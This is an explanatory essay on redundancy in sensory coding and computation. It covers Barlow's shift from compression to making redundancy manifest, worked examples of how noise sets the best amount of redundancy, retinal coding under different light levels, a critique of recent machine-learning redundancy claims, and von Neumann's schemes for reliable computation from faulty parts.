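Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, explained why independence would be useful to an animal. To tell whether an event predicts a reward, the animal has to know how often the event occurs anyway. If the elements of a code are independent, the animal can work out the frequency of any combination from the frequencies of the elements. In the two-fibre example, it needs only the rates of X and Y to know that they should fire together in 2% of slots. If they fired together more often than that just before food, this would be a useful clue.

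Factorial codes also follow from the aim of making a network's outputs carry as much information as possible about its inputs. Nadal and Parga showed this for a network with one layer of outputs, assuming that the input had no noise, that the noise added to the outputs was vanishingly small, and that each output was a bounded and invertible function of its total input. When the output noise is tiny and has a fixed size, the most informative outputs are those with the highest joint entropy, and any dependence between outputs lowers that entropy. The result still holds approximately if the input noise is small compared with the output noise and the output noise is independent from one neuron to the next.

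According to *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), Atick and Redlich found that the best filter removes all correlations when the signal is strong relative to the noise, but smooths the input when the signal is weak.

### Recoding without discarding information

Attneave and Barlow both wrote about economy, but they disagreed about losing information. Attneave printed a square of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random. It contained 19,600 bits and no redundancy, yet it looked much the same all over. He wrote that if the pattern were a sofa's upholstery, a sender could just tell the receiver to fill the area with random cells of the same size. The sofa would look right, although the original pattern would be lost.

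Barlow's code is reversible, so a receiver can work out from the outputs in the table exactly which of A and B fired. In 1961, Barlow contrasted this with two other jobs a relay might do, both of which would discard much of the incoming information. It might detect a few key patterns, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap, or it might filter messages according to what other parts of the nervous system require. He thought real relays could do all three. In 2001, he accepted that the senses do lose information, so nobody could fully reconstruct their input.

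The kind of coding taking place isn't always obvious. Early in the visual pathway, neighbouring cells inhibit one another, which weakens the response to broad, even areas of light. Scientists often describe this as rejecting redundant information. Barlow argued in 2001 that other nerve fibres often carry the missing part, so the system has separated the two kinds of signal without discarding either. Separation can make faint detail easier to detect, because gradual changes in brightness no longer interfere with it.

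### Why Barlow changed his mind

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow concluded that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression. His main reasons for rejecting that emphasis were that the brain doesn't seem to compress sensory messages and that compressed messages would be unsuitable for much of what the brain does.

#### The number of neurons

The two human optic nerves together contain just over 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process their signals, probably has about a billion neurons. If the cortex has more capacity than the optic nerves but no more information about the image, its representation must be more redundant.

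Barlow knew in 1961 that the cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres. He thought he could reconcile this with his hypothesis if cortical neurons fired extremely rarely, since capacity depends on firing rate as well as on the number of neurons. Suppose each optic-nerve fibre fires ten times a second, with 100 time slots a second. By his formula, 500 times as many cortical neurons would have the same total capacity if each fired only about once every three minutes. By 2001, recordings from awake animals had raised the estimates of firing rates. Barlow still thought it just possible that the cortex has a large reserve of almost silent neurons, but he saw no convincing evidence for one.

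The numbers are good evidence against compression in the cortex, but not proof that redundancy rises. Barlow's formula ignores noise, so it overstates how much information real neurons can carry. The visual cortex also receives signals from other parts of the brain, so some of its activity may represent information that didn't come through the optic nerves.

More direct evidence comes from *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026), which reports that monkeys' neural responses became more redundant as the animals learned a task. Redundancy also rose within single trials, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, as the monkeys gathered evidence. These results are compatible with an earlier study's finding that the average noise correlation between pairs of neurons in visual cortex fell during learning, because average noise correlation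 is a different quantity from redundancy and generally a poor guide to how much information neurons share.

Compression is more plausible in the retina, which has far more light-sensitive cells than the optic nerve has fibres. But Barlow doubted even this comparison, because the light-sensitive cells respond much more slowly than the fibres and only a small proportion of them are within their working range in moderate or bright light. The fall in capacity may therefore be smaller than the difference in numbers implies.

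#### Counting events

Barlow's other reason was that learning depends on estimating how often things happen. A compressed code fully uses a small number of neurons, so each is active about half the time and helps represent many different events. Ten such neurons can label 1,024 events, but they are poorly suited to counting how often each one occurs.

Suppose, for example, that neuron X fires alone for one event, neuron Y fires alone for another, and both fire for a third. If X has fired 50 times and Y has fired 40 times, the third event may have happened anywhere from 0 to 40 times. Neither neuron fires only for the third event, so its count isn't stored anywhere. The brain could estimate the event's frequency from the activity of both neurons and correct for the average overlap, but the estimate would still vary more than a direct count, and learning would be slower.

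Barlow reported that, in a simple model, counting R different events reliably takes about R neurons, whereas log₂ R are enough to tell the events apart. For a million events, that means about a million neurons instead of 20.

The figures come from Gardner-Medwin and Barlow's *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations* (2001), which measures efficiency as the smallest possible variance of a frequency estimate divided by its actual variance. At 50% efficiency, an animal needs about twice as much experience to learn equally well. The simpler of the paper's two models can count fewer events at this efficiency than it has cells. In the other, connections change when the cells at both ends are active together, and the number of events it can count is limited to 0.1 to 0.25 times the number of connections.

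The limit on connections weakens the claim that R events need R neurons. If every cell connected to every other, 2,000 to 3,000 cells would have enough connections to count a million events. That is still over a hundred times as many cells as a compressed code would use, so the objection to extreme compression holds. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow also found that sharing neurons between events has an advantage, because a shared code can detect and count many rare events that nobody foresaw.

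Using a separate neuron for each important event may also help with input noise. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000) argued in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* that a brain can detect features in noisy data very efficiently if it represents them this way.

### From hidden to manifest redundancy

Barlow proposed in 2001 that sensory coding should turn hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy rather than compress the input. Redundancy is hidden when it lies in how elements occur together, and manifest when it shows in how often each element occurs by itself.

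In the two-fibre example, the fibres could carry 2 bits per slot if they fired independently and half the time. The message contains 1.19 bits, so 0.81 bits of capacity are unused both before and after recoding. Before recoding, 0.45 bits are manifest, because each fibre is silent most of the time, and 0.36 bits are hidden in the tendency of A and B to fire together. After recoding, all 0.81 bits are manifest. The redundancy fell from 23% to 2% in the earlier calculation only because Barlow's 1961 formula treats a low firing rate as a limit on capacity. If capacity depends only on the number of fibres, recoding removes no redundancy.

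Barlow therefore suggested in 2001 that saving impulses, which he had introduced as a way to reduce redundancy, might be better regarded as a way to make redundancy visible. It would also save energy, since impulses in the cortex use a lot of it. A code that saves impulses may need many neurons, but only a few are active at once, and each impulse then carries more information.

Barlow was less sure how to measure success. Two neurons that tend not to fire at the same time overlap less, which makes events easier to count. But their negative correlation is also statistical structure, so it increases redundancy by Shannon's definition. He suggested that reducing overlap might be a better aim than reducing redundancy.

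### What the revision says about noise

Barlow acknowledged in 2001 that redundancy can correct errors and that this is likely to be important in the brain, since sense organs and nerve pathways both add noise. But he called correcting these errors a separate problem and did not consider it further. So the revised principle, like the original, offers no way to protect a network from noise in its own parts.

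An animal that knows the regularities of an important sound can pick it out of input noise with detectors that match it and exclude everything else. Barlow gave the example of hearing one's own name whispered across a noisy room. Knowing an irrelevant pattern also helps, because a system can subtract the pattern and detect what is left more easily.

These examples reflect his wider view that brains need to estimate probabilities. An animal has to judge which hypotheses about its surroundings are likely to be true, and it needs to know which things usually occur together. Compression would serve this purpose only incidentally. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* similarly interprets its results as evidence that the activity of sensory neurons combines current input with prior knowledge.

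### Later uses of Barlow's name

Several recent works still describe the principle in its 1961 form or attribute to it the economy in number of neurons that Barlow later abandoned. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a dissertation, explains efficient coding, the usual modern name for the idea, as encoding sensory information in as few neurons as possible. In his revision, Barlow specifically called this kind of economy a bad idea. The dissertation does refer readers to his 2001 paper for his updated view.

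In machine learning, his name is best known from *Barlow Twins* (2021), a method for training networks on unlabelled images. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains the method using his 1961 principle that reducing redundancy is important for organising sensory messages. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) describes how the method penalises correlations between pairs of units, which can leave redundancy in larger groups.

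*Binary Sparse Codes* also bases its account of redundancy reduction on Barlow's early papers. Sparse codes are closer to his later view, because they limit how many neurons are active at once but can still use a large number in total. Citing Barlow in support of a network with fewer units is harder to justify, because he withdrew that part of his argument and had made it only for units without noise.

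## How much redundancy is best at a given noise level

Shannon's noisy line and Barlow's noiseless pathways pose the same problem of getting as much information as possible through a limited channel, so one calculation can cover both. The best amount of redundancy depends on how noisy the input is, how noisy the outputs are, and which resource is scarce.

### Two correlated signals

Suppose a network receives two signals, such as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, each measured relative to its own average. Both signals are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Two output units have to carry as much information about the signals as possible.

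The calculation is easier with the sum and the difference of the signals, each divided by √2. Their variances are

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9 and (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1.

Engineers call such combinations modes. The two modes are uncorrelated, and anyone who knows both can work out the original signals.

Each signal arrives with independent input noise of variance N, so each mode also has noise of variance N. The network multiplies each mode by a gain. The power P of a mode is its variance after the gain, including the input noise, and the two powers may add up to at most 2. The network then turns the modes back into two outputs by taking their sum and difference again, and each output adds its own noise of variance 1. Turning the modes back changes neither the total power nor the information.

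Let a be the share of a mode's power that is input noise, which is N divided by the mode's variance plus N. The mode then carries

I = ½ log₂ [(1 + P)/(1 + aP)]

bits about the signals. The numerator is the mode's total variance at the output, and the denominator is the part that comes from noise. A little extra power increases the information in proportion to

(1 − a)/[(1 + P)(1 + aP)].

If this value is higher for one mode, moving power to that mode helps. The split is therefore best when the two values are equal, or when the mode with the lower value has no power left.

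Without input noise, a is zero for both modes and the best split is equal. Each mode has a power of 1 and carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit. The network achieves this by multiplying the difference by about 3.2 and the sum by about 0.73. This whitens the outputs, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Because the signals are Gaussian, the outputs are also independent, as in Barlow's factorial code. More output noise would reduce the information, but an equal split would still be best.

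Input noise of 0.01 makes up about 0.5% of the sum's power and 9% of the difference's. At an equal split, a small increase in power now adds about 19% more information in the sum than in the difference. The two gains are equal at the best split, which gives the sum a power of about 1.16 and the difference 0.84. That split carries 0.938 bits, only slightly more than the equal split's 0.933.

With input noise of 1, noise makes up 34% of the sum's power and 91% of the difference's. Even when the sum has all the power, the gain from a little more power is larger in the sum (0.129) than in the difference (0.091). The best split therefore gives the difference no power, and the sum carries ½ log₂ (3/1.69) = 0.41 bits. An equal split would give 0.29 bits from the sum and 0.03 from the difference, or 0.32 in total. Giving all the power to the sum is a form of Shannon's repetition, because both outputs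 then carry the same quantity, each with its own output noise, and a receiver can average them to halve the variance of that noise.

| Input noise | Power of sum and difference | Bits at best split | Bits at equal split | Correlation of outputs before output noise | Redundancy at best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.16 and 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.4% |
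| 0.1 | 1.68 and 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.00 and 0 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1 | 21% |

The change from whitening to repetition is gradual up to an input noise of 0.38, where the difference loses the last of its power.

The last column gives the unused share of the outputs' capacity. With a total power of 2 and output noise of 1, that capacity is 1 bit. At an input noise of 1, an equal split uses all of it, but 0.68 bits describe the input noise and only 0.32 describe the signals. The best split uses 0.79 bits, of which 0.41 describe the signals. Leaving capacity unused helps here because it would mostly carry input noise.

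### When connections are the scarce resource

The aim of maximising information long predates current neural networks. Linsker proposed the infomax principle in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*. It states that each layer should develop connections that make its outputs convey as much information as possible about its inputs, despite noise in the processing. Such a layer encodes the features that vary most relative to the noise. In one of Linsker's examples, the input is a blurry disk of activity that can appear anywhere. Noise hardly changes the disk's position, but it changes other details as much as they differ between disks, so the most informative layer encodes the position.

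The best solution also depends on which of the layer's resources are limited. The simplest model in Linsker's *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* limits the connections by requiring the squares of each cell's connection strengths to add up to 1. Every cell in this model has the same amount of internal noise.

The solution for this model resembles pouring a fixed amount of water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor's height at each mode is the noise variance divided by the mode's variance, so it is low for strong modes and high for weak ones. The water settles to a common level, and its depth at each mode is the square of the best gain. In an example with 64 inputs, where nearby inputs resembled one another, the water covered only the 13 smoothest modes, so the best gain for the other 51 was zero.

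Under this rule, the difference between the two correlated signals gets no share when internal noise is above 0.21, so both outputs carry the sum. With internal noise of 0.01, the gains are almost equal and the outputs have a correlation of 0.91, about the same as the inputs. The outputs never become whitened, however low the noise, because the network would have to amplify the difference more than the sum. Under this limit, that would use up connection strength on a weak signal. Low noise produces whitening only when the limit is on output power.

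Linsker found similar effects in models closer to biology, in which long connections were noisier than short ones. The best cells responded positively to the centre of a small region and negatively to its surroundings, like many cells in the retina. As he increased the noise from 0.001 to 20, the centres became broader, the negative surroundings became weaker, and the regions covered by neighbouring cells overlapped more. When he also limited the variance of the outputs and added some noise after that limit, the negative surroundings became stronger and the cells responded less to overall brightness, which is a step towards whitening. Adding a very large amount of noise after the limit weakened the surroundings again.

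Internal noise can also increase the best amount of redundancy when output power is limited, as long as the input contains a little noise. In the two-signal example with input noise of 0.01, all the power should go to the sum once the output noise variance exceeds about 21. Information then grows almost in proportion to power, so there is little benefit in splitting the power between two modes, and it is better to use only the sum, which is the cleaner mode.

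### More units than signals

Both examples so far have as many outputs as inputs. If there are more units than independent signals, some units must carry overlapping information.

Suppose several units carry the same Gaussian signal with power 1, and each adds its own noise of variance 1. One unit carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, two together carry ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits, which is 58% more, and four carry 1.16 bits. If the noise variance were only 0.01, one unit would carry 3.33 bits and two would carry 3.83, which is 15% more.

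Copies help here because each unit adds its own power. If the units had to share a fixed total, two units with half the power each would carry the same information as one unit with all of it. Similarly, in Linsker's model, two neighbouring cells, each with twice the noise variance, jointly convey the same information as one cell with the original noise.

Doi and Lewicki used units with noise and limited capacity to model how the visual cortex might represent images. They argued that such a system should not aim only to remove redundancy, because only redundancy can reduce the effects of noise. Their model balances removing redundancy against reducing the effects of noise. Like earlier models without this balance, it produces units that respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small region, but it predicts a different organisation of the whole population. It also suggests that the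 visual cortex may have so many more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres because the extra neurons make up for the noise and limited capacity of each one.

In the supplementary material to *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons*, Doi compared two simulated populations of neurons that encoded the same 100-dimensional input. Input noise and total cost were the same, but the neurons in one population were noisier. The best code for that population was more redundant.

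Tkačik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a model of neurons that fire or stay silent and influence one another. They looked for the connections that let the population carry the most information about its input. When the neurons were reliable, the best connections tended to remove correlations from the input. When the neurons were noisy, the best connections made the neurons reinforce one another, which helped correct errors. The solution changed smoothly from one to the other, as in the two-signal example.

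### The retina in bright and dim light

The eye is a natural test of these ideas because the quality of its input changes so much over a day. Light arrives as separate photons whose number varies at random, and in dim light this variation is large compared with the signal. A retina that carries as much information as possible should therefore whiten its input in bright light and whiten it less in dim light.

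In *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, Atick and Redlich (1990) proposed that the early visual system reduces a generalised form of redundancy while preserving a set amount of information. Without noise, this is the same as Barlow's hypothesis, but with noise it leads to very different strategies. They reported that their solution agreed with retinal measurements at all signal-to-noise levels.

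*Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) explained the calculation in more detail. The modes are now patterns of light and dark stripes, and the spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of stripe pairs per degree of the visual field. Coarse patterns, which have low frequencies, correspond to the sum in the two-signal example, and fine patterns correspond to the difference. Field had found from measurements of natural images that the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. To whiten such images, the retina would have to amplify each pattern in proportion to its frequency.

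Photon noise has about the same power at every frequency, so full whitening would amplify it most at high frequencies, where the signal is weakest. Even noise that was harmless in the original image could become serious. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, likewise concluded that the need to suppress input noise limits how far the retina can whiten.

#### What the measurements show

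Atick compared the theory with several sets of measurements. In bright light, the eye's response to coarse patterns rose roughly in proportion to frequency, as whitening requires, but above a certain frequency it stopped rising and then fell. In dim light, recordings from cats and monkeys showed that the retina mostly passed coarse patterns and suppressed fine ones.

He also compared the theory with a study by Van Nes and Bouman, who measured the faintest stripes that people could see at different light levels. The fainter the stripes a person can see, the higher their contrast sensitivity. The theory predicts that contrast sensitivity hardly changes with the light level for coarse patterns, but grows with the square root of the light level for fine ones, because the signal-to-noise ratio of photons grows at that rate. The predicted curves matched the measurements reasonably well over a wide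 range of light levels.

This is good evidence that noise limits whitening, but it's less conclusive than the curves make it look. Atick called the match a parameter-free prediction, which is generous because he had to choose several constants, although none of them changed with the light level. He also simplified the problem by filtering out noise first and then whitening what remained, instead of optimizing both steps together. He admitted that no strong experimental evidence had guided his choice of noise filter.

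The measurements on people also reflect the whole visual system, including the brain. In recordings from single cells, the best frequency changes less with the light level than the theory predicts. Atick thought the mismatch arose because the theory assumes that all cells have the same filter.

None of these comparisons measures redundancy directly. Puchalla and colleagues did so in 2005 by recording from many output cells of salamander retinas at once and estimating how much information pairs of cells shared. They found substantial redundancy, so the cells' signals are far from independent. The theory predicts some redundancy when cells are noisy. But the redundancy they found could also have other explanations, such as a need to keep working when cells fail, and the finding doesn't show that the amount is optimal for the noise level.

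#### Colour

Atick's account of colour uses almost the same two signals as the worked example. The eye has some cells most sensitive to red light and others most sensitive to green, but their sensitivities overlap, so their signals are strongly correlated. The sum of the two signals describes brightness and the difference describes colour.

Colour is the weaker mode, so noise affects it more. In the model, the noise filter removes fine detail from the colour difference at frequencies where it still lets brightness through, so the best system resolves colour less sharply than brightness.

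The overlap differs between animals. The peak sensitivities of the two types of cell are about 30 nanometres apart in one species of macaque and about 90 in goldfish. The colour difference should therefore be a weaker signal in macaques, and Atick used this to explain why primates' retinas encode colour differently from those of shallow-water fish. But nobody had measured the full statistics of natural colours at the time, so he assumed a simple form for them.

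#### A single cell in bright light

A cell with only one output has nothing to decorrelate, but it can still waste capacity by using some response levels too rarely. Laughlin tested this in the blowfly. He measured how often different contrasts occurred in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then calculated the response curve that would use every level equally often. This curve is steepest at the most common contrasts. According to Atick, the responses Laughlin recorded from the fly's cells were very close to the predicted curve. The test took place in bright light, so it supports Barlow's idea only when noise is low.

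### Maximum entropy in an image classifier

Weichwald, Fomina and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Coding in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, asked what makes a layer's code robust when noise affects its units' values before they reach the next layer. They assumed that the noise is additive and independent of everything else. In that case, an upper bound on the decoding error is lowest for the code with the highest joint entropy. This code need not be factorial, meaning that its units need not be independent, because if each unit's entropy can vary, a code with some dependence between units can have higher joint entropy than a factorial one.

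Their result suggests a convenient training method, because a network can increase its entropy without labels. But the result assumes noiseless inputs, and in the two-signal example the method fails when the input is noisy. With input noise of 1, the equal split gives the outputs 0.21 bits more entropy than the best split, but the extra entropy comes from the noise, and the outputs carry less information about the signals.

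Weichwald and colleagues also looked for signs of high entropy in VGG, a 16-layer image classifier. They reasoned that if training had tuned the network to its images, a different mixture of images would lower the entropy. Entropy is hard to measure for so many units, so they measured correlations between pairs of units and treated low correlations as a sign of high entropy. They compared the correlations for 5,000 images, which had the same proportions of the 1,000 classes as the training set, with those for 1,000 random mixtures. Only 33 of the random mixtures lowered more correlations than they raised in layer 14, and only 7 did in layer 15.

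These results fit the hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation. A random mixture contains too many images of some classes and too few of others. Units that respond to the same common class will then tend to be active together, which could raise correlations even in a network that training had not tuned in this way. The experiment also added no noise, so it can't show whether the low correlations made the classifier more robust.

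### The claim that learning has an optimal redundancy

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue more broadly that learning works best at an intermediate level of redundancy, R*. They say a network becomes fragile below this level, and its units collapse into copies of one another above it. They present this as a correction to Shannon, but they wrongly describe his theory as dealing with noiseless transmission, when his coding theorem is about noisy channels.

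#### Two different measures

Bi and colleagues define redundancy as the distance between the units' actual joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Their definition covers a family of distances, including the total correlation, which is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The total correlation corresponds to Barlow's hidden redundancy and leaves out manifest redundancy, such as the redundancy of a unit that is nearly always silent.

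Their experiments use another measure, spectral redundancy, which is based on the variances of a layer's modes. It is 0 when the variance is spread evenly over all modes and close to 1 when one mode has nearly all of it. Bi and colleagues treat this as a version of the same quantity, but the two measures can disagree. Two Gaussian units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a spectral redundancy of 0.39 and a total correlation of 1.2 bits. Two independent units with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same spectral redundancy but a total correlation of zero.

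#### The mathematical argument

The theory has two main lemmas, one for each side of the supposed optimum.

The capacity lemma assumes that the entropies of the individual units add up to at most a fixed budget. The layer's joint entropy, and so the information it can carry about the task, is then at most that budget minus the total correlation. Enough redundancy must therefore harm performance, but this limit may matter only in extreme cases. A label from 100 equally common classes needs only 6.6 bits, so a layer with hundreds of units can be highly redundant and still carry it.

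In their robustness lemma, Bi and colleagues assert without proof that when a network's units are almost independent, a small increase in redundancy reduces errors under noise, dropped units or adversarial perturbations. They argue that independent units have no backups and refer to general results from coding theory, and their appendix repeats this argument in words. They give no specific noise model and derive no formula for the error.

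The two-signal example shows that the argument does not hold in general. With output noise but no input noise, independent outputs carry 1 bit, while outputs with the same power and a correlation of 0.68 carry only 0.91 bits. Whether extra redundancy helps depends on the kind of noise and the limits of the system, and the lemma specifies neither in enough detail.

The theorem that combines the lemmas also uses the capacity lemma's lower bound on the error as an upper bound, and the robustness lemma's upper bound as a lower bound. Even if the theorem used them correctly, the bounds would not prove that the error has a minimum at an intermediate redundancy, because the error curve can rise and fall in many ways between them.

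Another theorem in the paper assumes that the reconstruction error falls as redundancy increases from its minimum and rises as redundancy approaches its maximum. This assumes the U shape that the theory is supposed to explain. The theorem then adds a penalty for redundancy and concludes that the total still has an intermediate minimum. This doesn't always follow, because a large enough penalty would move the minimum to the lowest redundancy.

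#### The experiment

Bi and colleagues tested the theory on a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of images. They hid 75% of each image and trained the network four times, with different penalties on spectral redundancy. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal signals to recognise the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard image collection.

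| Spectral redundancy | Reconstruction error on validation images | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (no penalty) | 0.0293 | 35.6% |
| 0.96 (weak penalty) | 0.0293 | 36.3% |
| 0.51 | 0.0297 | 41.4% |
| 0.19 | 0.0315 | 39.6% |

Most of these results support reducing redundancy. Lowering it from 0.96 to 0.51 raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and even the network with the least redundancy did better than the one without a penalty. The only evidence that an intermediate level is best is the drop in accuracy from 41.4% to 39.6% between two networks. Bi and colleagues used the same random seed for every run and reported no repeats, so it's unclear how much of that difference is due to chance. The strongest penalty also increased the reconstruction error by about 7%, so it may have lowered accuracy by interfering with the network's main task, regardless of its effect on redundancy.

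Bi and colleagues limit their claim, expecting that networks trained to tell images apart, rather than reconstruct them, may still do best with as little redundancy as possible.

The experiment is also weak evidence about noise robustness, because it measured accuracy on ordinary images, without added noise, damaged units or adversarial perturbations. A test of robustness would have to repeat the four training runs at several noise levels. In the two-signal example, the best correlation between the outputs rises from 0 to 1 as input noise increases, so an R* measured on clean images might be wrong for noisy ones.

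## Reliable computation from unreliable parts

Shannon's theorem allows the channel to be noisy but assumes a perfect decoder. A computer made of faulty parts has no such decoder, because the gates that correct errors also make errors. If the last gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at least 1% of the time, however reliable the rest of the machine is.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) took up this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on five lectures. He called the basic parts of a machine organs, and assumed that each fails with the same probability ε, independently of the others. Without correction, the errors build up. In slides named after the lectures, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) analyse a memory that stores one binary digit by feeding an organ's output back into its input.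 After s passes, the digit is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

If ε is 0.5%, this falls to 68% after 100 passes and to 50.3% after 500, when the memory holds almost no information.

### The majority organ

Von Neumann's main tool was the majority organ, which has three inputs and outputs whichever value at least two of them carry. Suppose the inputs should all be the same, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Together these have probability

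η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A machine can produce three independent outputs in this way and vote again on those. The table shows the error rate after each successive vote, starting with inputs that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Votes in a row | ε = 1% | ε = 8% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 10.4% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 10.5% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 10.6% | 30.9% |
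| 5 | 1.0% | 10.6% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 47.4% |

When the organs rarely fail, the error rate soon settles just above their failure rate, ε. But if they fail 20% of the time, each vote increases the error rate, pushing it towards 50%.

The change happens at ε = 1/6. When the inputs are right only slightly more than half the time, a perfect majority vote increases their advantage over chance by half, so inputs that are right 51% of the time give a majority that is right about 51.5% of the time. The organ's own failures then multiply that advantage by 1 − 2ε. The signal survives repeated votes only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) > 1, or ε < 1/6.

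This calculation covers only majority votes, but Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no arrangement of three-input gates into a formula tolerates more noise. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If and only if the noise is below 1/6, such formulas can compute any logical function while keeping the error under a fixed level that is better than chance.

### Alternating votes and operations

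A vote helps only when its inputs are copies of one signal. When an organ combines different signals, an error in any of them can make the output wrong, so the output's error probability can be as high as ε + 3η.

Von Neumann's first construction alternates votes with useful operations. Before each operation, the machine computes every input on three separate copies of the circuit and takes a majority vote. If components fail 0.41% of the time and each copy is wrong 2% of the time, the vote lowers the error to 0.53%, and the operation raises it to at most 0.41% + 3 × 0.53% = 2%. The error therefore stays at or below 2% however many operations follow.

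This balance is possible only if ε is below 0.73%. At that limit, the error settles at 6%. Von Neumann noted that the limit is not absolute, because voting several times before each operation would raise it. The limit of 1/6 would still apply.

The construction needs too many organs to be practical. Each extra layer of operations requires three copies of everything before it, so the number of organs roughly triples with every layer. For a calculation 160 layers deep, von Neumann estimated that the number would grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^76, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

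### Bundles and restoring steps

His second construction, multiplexing, replaces every line in the machine with a bundle of N lines that should all carry the same digit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its lines carry a 1, as 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise.

To perform an operation on bundles, the machine runs N organs side by side, each taking one line from every input bundle. This can increase the share of wrong lines. Von Neumann gave the example of a majority operation on three bundles of five lines. Two bundles should carry 1, but each has one wrong line, and the third correctly carries 0. If the two wrong lines go to different organs, only three of the five output lines carry 1, so the share of wrong lines doubles from 20% in each of those two bundles to 40% in the output.

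The machine therefore needs a restoring step after each operation to pull the bundle back towards all 1s or all 0s. This step splits each line into three, shuffles the resulting lines, and feeds them in threes to N majority organs. If a fraction α of the original lines is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the output lines will be wrong. With perfect organs, an error rate of 20% falls to 10.4% after one restoring step, 3.0% after two and 0.3% after three.

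Faulty organs keep the share of wrong lines from falling below about ε, but this no longer limits the reliability of the message. If 1% of the lines in a bundle of 10,000 are wrong on average, about 100 are wrong at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 700. The bundle is far more reliable than any of its lines, provided the machine doesn't reduce it to a single line. Gács (1986) wrote in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that information in an unreliable environment must be kept in encoded form. One computation can pass its encoded output straight to the next, and only an outside observer needs to decode it.

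The shuffling matters because three lines split from the same line are all right or all wrong together, so a vote among them wouldn't correct any errors. Von Neumann warned that, without shuffling, a machine with feedback could store its errors and keep repeating them. He suggested a specific way to rearrange the lines as a plausible guess, but didn't prove that it works.

#### How large the bundles must be

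For the full calculation, von Neumann switched to NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any logic circuit. Because each NAND gate inverts its signal, a restoring step takes two rounds of gates. The method works only if the gates fail less than 1.07% of the time. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated how often a whole bundle would malfunction in one operation. The editor of a 2010 edition found a mistake in one of his formulas and recalculated the figures.

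| Lines in a bundle | Chance of malfunction, 1952 | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The corrections hardly affect the design, since a few per cent more lines make up for them.

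One of von Neumann's examples was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it must perform about 1.4 × 10^13 operations without an error, which requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. For a nervous system with 10^13 basic parts that should go 10,000 years without a serious error, he calculated that each bundle would need 28,000 lines.

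The bundle size grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, which makes deep calculations possible. Multiplexing still requires a huge number of gates, about three for every line in the bundle. Reliable communication needs far less redundancy. A line that flips 0.5% of its digits has a capacity of 0.955 bits per digit, so a long code needs only about 5% more digits than the message. Von Neumann called multiplexing impractical with the components of 1952, though not unreasonable for a brain. He doubted that brains work this way, partly because the scheme follows a plan from mathematical logic so rigidly.

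#### Assumptions about the faults

Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent failure probability unrealistic. Real failure rates may differ between parts, depend on the inputs and drift with time. Tung and colleagues simulated chip faults that violate this assumption because they are permanent and recur at regular intervals.

Gács objected to the wiring, which von Neumann had to assume was free of errors. The shuffled connections can't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and longer wires are presumably more likely to fail.

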